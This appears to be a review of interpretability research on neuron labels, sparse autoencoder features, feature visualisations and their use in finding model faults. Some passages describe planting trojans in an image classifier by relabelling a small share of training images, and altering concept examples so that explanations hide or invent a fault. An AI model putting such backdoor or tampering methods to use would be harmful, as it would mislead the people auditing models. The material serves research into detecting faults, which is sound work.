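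Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in one collection have little in common with those in another. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the ten most extreme are often similar to one another whatever the neuron detects. Third, people are good at finding patterns. Some annotators reported about 0.5 patterns per set, and one reported 1.6.

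The second cause would affect any direction, not just neurons. The experiment supports this, since annotators agreed on a pattern for 82% of randomly chosen directions, about the same as for neurons. Network Dissection gave a different result for images. When Bau and colleagues replaced the units in a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random mixtures of those units, the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%. The two findings may be compatible because Network Dissection is a stricter test. It requires overlap with a labelled concept across the whole dataset, whereas the annotators looked for anything that ten sentences had in common.

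Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Some patterns hold across datasets. Within each of the four datasets, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. About 2% of pairs showed the same trend in all four.

### Testing whether a label fits

Like the BERT annotators, people who check labels often look only at the strongest examples. Bau and colleagues showed people 15 highly activating images per unit and asked whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

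Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this check is too lenient. They imagine a unit that responds only to pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table scores four possible labels in three ways.

| Label | Share of active images that show the concept | Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | Overlap |
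|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score, which uses only the active images, cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only the overlap identifies "pet" as the correct label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for 18 scoring methods. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of the concept's labels, which made the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added false labels until the concept was twice as common, which made it too broad. A sound method should give a lower score in both cases. The score based on active images alone never fell in the extra labels test. Only five methods passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the overlap score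 that Network Dissection uses. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly.

When Oikarinen and colleagues tested the methods on units with a known meaning, such as those in a classifier's last layer, correlation was best at identifying the right labels. But even a sound score can't reveal a false label if it is calculated from the altered images. For example, the label "bed" had a reasonable overlap of 0.17.

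### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

Many researchers now label features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. A language model usually writes each feature's label from the texts that activate it most, much as MILAN captions a unit's top images.

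*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* examines the effect of changing a single token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The labels stay fixed, but different features become active, so a user reading the labels gets a different account of the text. In one of Google's Gemma 2 models, a calculated change left only 20% to 30% of the most active features in place. The model's own activations changed much less, and a simple classifier could still detect the text's topic from them. The weakness therefore seems to lie mainly in the sparse autoencoder.

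Even when a word was replaced with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of the most active features remained among the most active, depending on the model. Synonyms never switched the individually selected features on or off, but calculated changes switched off about 90% of those tested. A strongly active feature is therefore a safer guide than the full list of most active features when the rewording is harmless. None of these experiments altered the texts that a language model uses to write the labels. Altering those texts would be the closest equivalent of the attack on probing images.

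A label can also fit the texts it was based on and fail on others. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne chose features that had labels about content and responded to the same sentence in English and Russian. In a late layer, these features failed to respond to 7% of reworded English sentences, 26% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% in Cyrillic.

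Karne acknowledges that choosing features that respond to English and Russian makes Serbian look worse by comparison. This choice favours neither Serbian alphabet, so the difference between the alphabets is the stronger evidence. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" failed to respond to a sentence about a Polish skier only when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic. A user could not tell this from the label. Karne suspects that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in the model's training data.

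The features themselves depend on how researchers train the sparse autoencoder. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that a different random starting point can produce a very different set of features, and finds that training on text unlike the model's own data makes this worse. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that reappear across training runs with those that do not. "Substring" occurred in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32% respectively. A label about fragments of spelling is therefore more likely to belong to a feature that another training run would not reproduce.

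## How far can a visualisation be trusted when nothing has been altered?

Even when neither the examples nor the network has been altered, a feature visualisation is only a rough guide to how a unit responds to photographs. People who study one can predict a unit's most extreme responses better than chance, but real top-activating images help them at least as much. A finding by Geirhos and colleagues may explain why. In most layers of an unmanipulated InceptionV1, visualisations of a class are little more similar to photographs of that class than photographs of other things are.

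### Comparing visualisations with photographs, layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues reason that a good visualisation should activate much the same units as photographs of the same thing when it is fed back into the network. For example, a picture synthesised for "cat" should activate units for paws and fur, as cat photographs do. They tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1, because each unit there stands for a known class.

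For every layer, they calculated the average similarity between the activations from photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), from photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and from photographs of a class and visualisations of it ($r_{\text{vis}}$). They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations rather than their sizes. They then rescaled the result:

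$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the visualisations resemble photographs of the class as closely as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means the visualisations resemble the class photographs no more than photographs of something else do.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour, but they expect similarity in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and more complex things.

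The test covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations of each. InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing every pair of photographs in the ImageNet validation set would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers compared only a sample.

Visualisations look unlike any photograph, but ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain their low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recalculating the two reference values with photographs from other collections, including ImageNet-V2, on which standard models are roughly 10% to 15% less accurate, and NINCO, which contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than photographs and visualisations were. Visualisations may, however, be far more unfamiliar than the photographs in these collections.

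The comparison may still understate the resemblance between visualisations and photographs, because it counts two images as similar only if the same channels respond in the same places. In InceptionV1's largest layer, it uses 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. Photographs of an animal often place it near the centre, whereas a visualisation may repeat eyes or fur across the whole frame. Position matters less towards the end of the network, where the activation maps are smaller, and this could account for part of the rise in similarity there. Averaging each channel over its map before comparing would show how much of the gap is due to position.

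The score is also unstable in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes. If the correlations were 0.30 for the same class and 0.28 for different classes, a change of 0.01 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ would move the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the two correlations differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the score of any one layer.

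A high score would not prove that a visualisation is right either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, yet its visualisation might show a realistic cow standing on grass. That picture would score highly and still lead viewers to think the unit detects cows.

### Why the highest response reveals so little

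Better optimisation would not remove a more basic limit. A visualisation shows roughly where a function is largest, and many functions share that point but differ elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues prove this with a pair of functions that have a single input. Here the input can be the brightness $x$ of a one-pixel image, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In their simplest form, the two functions are

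$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x).$$

The first unit's activation stays at 0 until mid-grey and then climbs to 1. The second unit's activation climbs immediately, reaches 1 at mid-grey and stays there. Both activations are lowest for a black pixel and highest for a white one. A slight slope in the flat stretches would break the ties without affecting the argument. A user who sees only the white pixel, the black pixel and their activations has the same information about both units.

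At mid-grey, however, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1. Let $g$ be the user's prediction for that point. It has to be the same for both units, so the two errors satisfy

$$|f_1 - g| + |g - f_2| \ \ge\ |f_1 - f_2| = 1.$$

At least one error is therefore 1/2 or more. A user who ignored the pictures and always guessed halfway between the lowest and highest activation would never be off by more than 1/2. Both functions are ordinary for a neural network. A single neuron can compute $f_1$, and $f_2$ is the difference between the outputs of two neurons, $\max(0, 2x) - \max(0, 2x-1)$.

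The general theorem covers any number of inputs. Let $\Phi(f)$ contain the images for which $f$ is lowest and highest, along with the two activations, and let $D$ be any rule that turns this information into a prediction for every image. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ of a given kind, there is a function $f'$ of the same kind with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

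This result holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. A second theorem shows that the user cannot tell whether the activation for a new image is nearer the highest or the lowest value. The table summarises these and several related results.

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its value, at least approximately? | Can the user tell whether a value is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
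|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It has a known maximum steepness | No | Only if the maximum is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
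| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for linear functions with several inputs may seem surprising, because these are so simple. Consider an image with two pixels of brightness $p$ and $q$, and the units

$$f_1 = 0.9p + 0.1(1-q), \qquad f_2 = 0.1p + 0.9(1-q).$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ both respond most when the first pixel is white and the second is black, so they have the same visualisation. But when both pixels are white, $f_1$ is 0.9 and $f_2$ is 0.1. The visualisation shows that a bright first pixel and a dark second pixel both increase the response, but not how much each one matters. Likewise, a picture full of eyes and fur doesn't show whether the unit depends mainly on the eyes or on the fur.

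This ambiguity arises because pixel values have limits. Geirhos and colleagues note that without limits, the best image for a linear function would be proportional to its weights and would reveal them. They add that a suitable penalty during optimisation might do the same for ordinary images.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorems rule out a guarantee, because a "no" in the table means that no rule works for every function of that kind. They don't establish how well people do with the units that training produces. If most units respond more strongly as a photograph comes to look more like the visualisation, a person who assumes this will usually be right. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but nobody knows how often training produces such functions.

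The same reasoning applies to real top-activating images, because a few of a function's highest values do not determine the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues say their theorems could be extended to cover these images. Yet people can make useful predictions from them, so the lack of a guarantee is a poor measure of their practical value.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether their theory matched human performance. If simple functions are easier to understand, people should do better with units that behave more like linear functions. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the optimisation from real photographs and measured how sharply its path turned. People were less accurate for units whose paths turned more, with a correlation of −0.36, but this held only for the first few steps. They found no relationship between accuracy and how far the whole path departed from a straight line,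 and they describe the evidence as very preliminary.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues measured how much visualisations help. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with real ones. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with real images. Without any reference images, they were close to chance.

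A second experiment with 23 participants found a larger gap, 72% versus 91%. People familiar with neural networks did no better than others. Choosing units with especially clear visualisations did not help much either, which suggests that the attractive pictures in publications are not much more informative than typical ones.

Real images may have an advantage in this task because the test photographs are also real, so a participant could match whole scenes without knowing which part mattered. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to understand how a network responds to natural images, which the task measures. But the task does not test Olah and colleagues' claim that synthetic images isolate the causes of a unit's response.

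Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If a visualisation shows that a unit responds to eyes, for example, participants who have seen it should pick the copy in which the eyes remain visible.

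Fifty people took part in each of five conditions. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% of the time with no reference images. Their accuracy was 66% to 67% with real photographs, with a mixture of real and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. The only significant differences were between having reference images and having none. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the other participants.

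| Experiment | No reference images | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 participants | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 participants | – | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 participants, with one reference image | – | 64% | 73% |
| Covered photographs, 50 participants per condition | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, synthetic images raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points in the first experiment but by only 7 in the test with covered photographs. Simple strategies can do nearly as well in that test. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63% accuracy, and so did always choosing the copy in which the square covered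 the plainer region.

The benefit was small partly because the task was difficult. For some photographs, the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. The squares also had a fixed size and shape, so they could not isolate a small feature precisely. But these problems affected every condition, so they don't explain why synthetic images had no clear advantage over real ones.

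### Other networks and less extreme photographs

The standard recipe for visualisations was tuned for InceptionV1, so these experiments tested it under favourable conditions. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1 (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Real images helped more than synthetic ones for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

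A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations gave significantly better results with synthetic images than the ordinary version. This makes sense because such a network should respond less to meaningless speckle, which leaves the optimiser fewer ways to raise the activation without producing anything recognisable. Real images were still far more helpful.

The weaker results for newer networks may be partly due to the visualisation method. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not retune every setting. They also point out that vision transformers have no generally accepted visualisation method. A better method could therefore narrow the gap for these networks.

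The test photographs so far were among those that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP's method. They kept the same reference images but used slightly less extreme test photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic reference images. It also fell sharply with real ones, and fell further as the test photographs became more ordinary.

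The harder test would be unfair if a unit did something different at lower activations. The activations tapered off smoothly, without separate peaks that might indicate distinct kinds of behaviour, but this doesn't rule out a difference, because images of different things can produce the same activation. The harder test is probably closer to ordinary use, since a user rarely knows in advance that a photograph is among the most extreme for a unit.

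### How much the strongest activations matter

Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the images that activate it most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, they set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of error that also takes confidence into account. For channel $k$ and image $x$, they define the impact as

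$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2},$$

where $\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x)$ and $\Delta L_k(x)$ are the contributions of the channel to accuracy and loss on that image, as fractions of the network's totals. They then ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of the impacts, ignoring whether each was helpful or harmful. The table shows the average share that comes from the top of the ranking.

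| Images included, starting with the most activating | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block of layers | Share of impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images has nearly eight times as much impact as an average image, but together they account for only 1.5% of the total. A synthetic image is usually even more extreme, because it activates the unit more strongly than any photograph.

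One ResNet-50 unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. A visualisation that maximises its activation would probably show snow and leave out the animals. Another unit responds to birds throughout its range, though the kind of bird varies with the level of activation. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted combination of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations.

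Setting a channel to zero may exaggerate the importance of ordinary images. If a channel's activation is about 1 for almost every photograph and 10 for a few, the 1 may act as a constant input to later layers. Removing it would then disturb the network on every image, even though it carries no information about what the image shows. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid most of this disturbance and probably increase the share of importance attributed to the top images. The choice of method therefore affects the exact percentages, but not the example of snow and dogs.

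### Making visualisations more faithful

Several methods try to make visualisations more like natural images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. Participants in the paper's human study found a vision transformer harder to interpret overall than ResNet50 or VGG16. Later tests found that MACO's pictures often fail to show the intended class clearly, so a natural balance of detail does not ensure recognisable content.

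*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer) matches the distribution of a picture's activations to that of real reference images, instead of maximising a unit's activation. The reference images are random photographs of the class when visualising a class, and the photograph patches that activate the unit most when visualising a unit inside the network.

To compare distributions, VITAL sorts the activations of each channel from lowest to highest. If a channel has $P$ positions, the quantity to minimise is

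$$\frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \big(z_{(i)} - \bar{r}_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest activation for the synthetic picture, and $\bar{r}_{(i)}$ is the average of the $i$-th lowest activations for the reference images. VITAL adds this up over the channels of a few layers.

Sorting discourages the repeated patterns common in ordinary visualisations. Suppose an eye channel has four positions and the reference photographs show one eye, which gives sorted activations of $(0, 0, 0, 5)$. A picture filled with eyes gives $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, for an error of 18.75. A picture with one eye has an error of 0 wherever the eye is, so the loss does not directly control where things appear. This may help explain why VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

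For units inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit. If grass appears behind most of the animals that activate an ear detector, channels that respond to grass will be active in the reference images but should have little relevance to the detector. The weighting serves a similar purpose to the gradient in faceted feature visualisation.

Görgün and colleagues used CLIP to identify the class shown in each picture. The table gives the share that CLIP identified correctly, both for visualisations of five networks and for real photographs that each network had classified correctly.

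| Network | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt | 3% | 7% | 64% | 66% |
| DenseNet121 | 5% | 9% | 59% | 71% |
| ViT-L-16 | 2% | 4% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10% | 18% | 56% | 66% |

They also asked 58 people to rate how well a picture matched a class name and how well a picture for an inner unit matched the unit's reference images. The participants then described pictures in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the correct class name. VITAL did best in all three tasks. Its median score for the descriptions was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

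These results show that VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise, but they are weaker evidence about what the network relies on. VITAL deliberately makes its pictures resemble photographs of the class, so people and CLIP should find them easier to name. In the second rating task, participants compared each picture with the same kind of images that VITAL had used to make it. If those images share an irrelevant background, the picture may include it too, unless the relevance estimates filter it out.

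VITAL would probably also do well in the layer-by-layer comparison of Geirhos and colleagues, because it directly optimises a related kind of similarity. A high score would therefore be less informative for VITAL than for a method that never uses photographs. Asking participants to predict the effect of covering part of an image would be a more independent test, especially if some of them saw only the reference photographs. If participants who saw VITAL's images did better than that group, the advantage would have to come from the synthesis, since both groups would depend on the same photographs.

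*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints can add biases from outside the network. It also criticises methods that guide an image generator with text prompts, because turning an image into a prompt loses information. It proposes an alternative, EnergyDPS, which is meant to avoid that loss.

Researchers still use the basic method in new fields. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) synthesises images that maximise class scores in networks trained on microscope images of tissue. Geirhos and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer comparison only on InceptionV1 and caution that other networks may give different results.

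## What does this mean for people who look for faults in a model?

Visual explanations can help people find faults in a model, but people who rely on them often miss faults that researchers have planted, even when nobody has tampered with the explanations. Tampering could also lead someone to reject a sound model or accept a faulty one. For now, the weaknesses of untampered explanations are probably the bigger problem, because there appear to be no public cases of anyone altering concept examples outside research.

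Much of debugging an image classifier is searching for shortcuts, or spurious signals, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training images but have no real connection with it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Test images from the same hospitals may not expose such a shortcut, because they contain the same cue. Someone who suspects a shortcut can inspect the network's units or compute a concept score, then decide whether to release the model, retrain it on better data or withdraw it.

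### The stop-sign classifier

Brown and Kvinge illustrate the danger with an imagined classifier for stop signs, which are red in North America. An attacker who alters the examples of "red" could make red look irrelevant to the classifier and reduce people's trust in it. An attacker who pushes the examples of "blue sky" towards "red" could make the sky look important. A user might then withdraw a classifier that works well, because the weather should not affect whether something is a stop sign.

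Both attacks make a sound model look faulty. The same method could also hide a real fault, such as a classifier's reliance on blue sky because most of its training photographs were taken on clear days.

| What the classifier relies on | Examples altered | What the user sees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | "Red", pushed away from red | Red looks irrelevant | Rejecting a sound model |
| Red | "Blue sky", pushed towards red | Sky looks important | Rejecting a sound model |
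| Blue sky | "Blue sky", pushed away from sky | Sky looks irrelevant | Accepting a faulty model |
| Blue sky | "Red", pushed towards sky | Red looks important | Accepting a faulty model |

A single altered set could cause both mistakes. Suppose that a layer has one channel for red and one for sky, and that clean examples of "blue sky" give the direction $(0, 4)$, while the altered examples give $(3, 0.5)$. For a sound classifier with the gradient $(2, 0)$, the attack raises the sensitivity to "blue sky" from 0 to 6. For a faulty classifier with the gradient $(0, 2)$, it lowers the sensitivity from 8 to 1. The sound classifier then looks six times as dependent on the sky as the faulty one.

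How badly this misleads the user depends on which score they use. The faulty classifier's sensitivity is still positive, so its original TCAV score for "blue sky" would stay high, but its magnitude score would drop sharply.

Nobody has run the stop-sign experiment. The attack on "blue sky" would probably do more damage than the attack on "red", because a classifier that ignores colour might still recognise the octagon and the lettering, whereas one that relies on blue sky is plainly defective. Accepting the defective model could also put a car on the road that misses stop signs under cloud, while rejecting a sound model wastes work.

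### What people decide when they see an explanation

Even accurate explanations do not always lead to good decisions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions, and saliency maps showing which regions had influenced those predictions, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

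With three kinds of saliency map, participants gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3, and a model that had learned to rely on the background 2, 2 and 3. Most said the maps for the second model did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They more firmly rejected models with other defects, such as one trained on wrong labels, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut often classifies familiar photographs correctly, so people often can't detect the fault from its predictions.

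A 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether it helps to know what to look for. They built models with known shortcuts by adding a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one chosen class. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images from other classes and measured the share that the model then assigned to the chosen class. They called a model spurious if this share was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

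They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants were told about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is a kind of saliency map, and influence functions pick out the training images that most affected a prediction.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
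|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who used TCAV and had been warned about the possible signals rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are unreliable for finding a shortcut nobody suspects. Among TCAV users, however, the warning lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 and that of the sound model from 4 to 3. The gap stayed at one point, so the warning may have made people more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

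Measurements without participants support the main conclusion more clearly. For models that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, TCAV scores revealed reliance on the tag or the stripes when the user tested for that signal. When the user tested only other concepts, the scores for sound and faulty models did not differ significantly, so a user who does not think to test for the right signal could miss the fault. TCAV also had trouble with the blurred background, even when the user tested for it directly.

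Saliency maps had the opposite problem of raising false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from the faulty model scored 0.65 to 0.81, but maps from a sound model still scored 0.46 to 0.61. For dog breeds, the simplest kind of map scored slightly higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A user could therefore reject a sound model even without an attacker.

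*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some types may be effective.

### Finding planted faults from synthetic images

Unlike a saliency map, feature visualisation does not need a photograph that exposes a fault, so it should be useful for finding faults when no such photograph is available. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. The researchers chose the triggers, so they knew what feature visualisation should reveal.

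| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork makes any photograph a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The object triggers are the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way. Casper and colleagues planted each one by changing only the labels of about one training image in 1,500.

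Nine methods were then used to synthesise images that might reveal each trigger. Each method produced 100 images per trojan. For each method, a different group of 100 people saw the best ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method got people above 50%, and the best reached 49%. Some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses. If a share $k$ of the answers came from people who recognised the trigger and the rest were random, then

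$$k + \frac{1-k}{8} = 0.49,$$

which gives $k \approx 0.42$. People therefore recognised the trigger in roughly two cases out of five. Showing them the images from all nine methods together helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers.

Feature visualisation with the Fourier parameterisation, which Brown and Kvinge also used, was among the least successful methods. Visualising the affected class with an image generated by a small auxiliary network was among the most successful. How the image is represented therefore matters a great deal, even when the optimiser maximises the same unit. Visualising the affected class also worked better than visualising ten inner units that contributed to it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern across many units, and that individual units add distracting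 detail.

In some ways the test was easier than real debugging. The researchers synthesised images for the class they knew to be affected, while a real user might have to search 1,000 classes without a list of eight answers to choose from. Trojans also tend to create unusually strong associations. But the test was harder in other ways, because the participants were members of the public who saw only ten images, while a specialist could follow up a hunch with further tests.

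A competition in 2024 suggests that this makes a difference. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an entry by Yun and others beat the record of 49%. Entrants could also use any method to identify four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four. Prototype Generation, a variant of feature visualisation, found three. Its creators noticed that simply maximising the class score tended to hide the trigger behind the class's ordinary features, so they changed the objective.

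Both entries that found all four triggers used methods that can compare the faulty network with a clean one. Such a comparison removes everything the two networks have in common, but people who debug a real model seldom have a clean copy of it. The competition also left the style triggers unsolved, although multiple methods had by then helped people find every trigger of the other two types.

One of the two successful methods, *TextCAVs* (2024), does not need concept images. It makes a concept direction from a word by translating CLIP's representation of the word into the activations of the network under study, so a user can test a new suspicion immediately. The method still needs images to learn the translation, but it uses a fifth of ImageNet's training set instead of 40 photographs of one concept.

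### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Newer tools automate much of the inspection, but most still describe a unit by the images that activate it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that takes about 30 top-activating images for each unit and crops them to the relevant region. A model such as CLIP converts each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the unit. Users can then search thousands of units by typing a word such as "watermark".

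Dreyer and colleagues audited how a ResNet-50 recognises an ox. They listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and looked for important units that matched something else. They found units associated with palm trees, watermarks, carts and Indian people, all of which often accompany oxen in ImageNet. In all 26 other classes they checked, the network also used some background or spurious feature, such as snow for shovels.

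They then generated pictures that contained the suspicious features but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. When the pictures contained only one of the features (palm trees, carts or people), the AUC was above 0.98. With all three together it was 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

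The inspection correctly found a shortcut, but only the generated pictures showed how much it mattered. One feature alone rarely made a picture look more like an ox than a real ox did, while the combination did so about 9% of the time. Someone who had seen only the palm-tree unit could easily have overestimated the fault.

The labels also need checking. Dreyer and colleagues say in one passage that unit 179 in the network's third block of layers detects long fur, and in another that it detects Indian people. This may be a slip, or the unit may respond to both.

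People who use sparse autoencoders still need example images. In *BlueGlass* (2025), a person labelled the features of an object detector by looking at the 64 examples that activated each one most. This revealed a feature for hands, which the researchers considered a spurious correlation.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how well such examples show what a feature responds to. They gave an OpenAI model the top-activating images for a feature and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. The network represented the two photographs similarly overall, but they differed strongly in that feature. The OpenAI model chose correctly 61% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset and the network, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images that hardly activated the feature raised this to between 68% and 77%. The task is hard by design,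 but it resembles debugging, in which a user has to distinguish a cue from whatever usually appears beside it.

It is also hard to know which autoencoder gives the clearest features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a score they had validated in a user study. A team that picks an autoencoder because it does well on one of these measures may therefore get features that people find no easier to understand.

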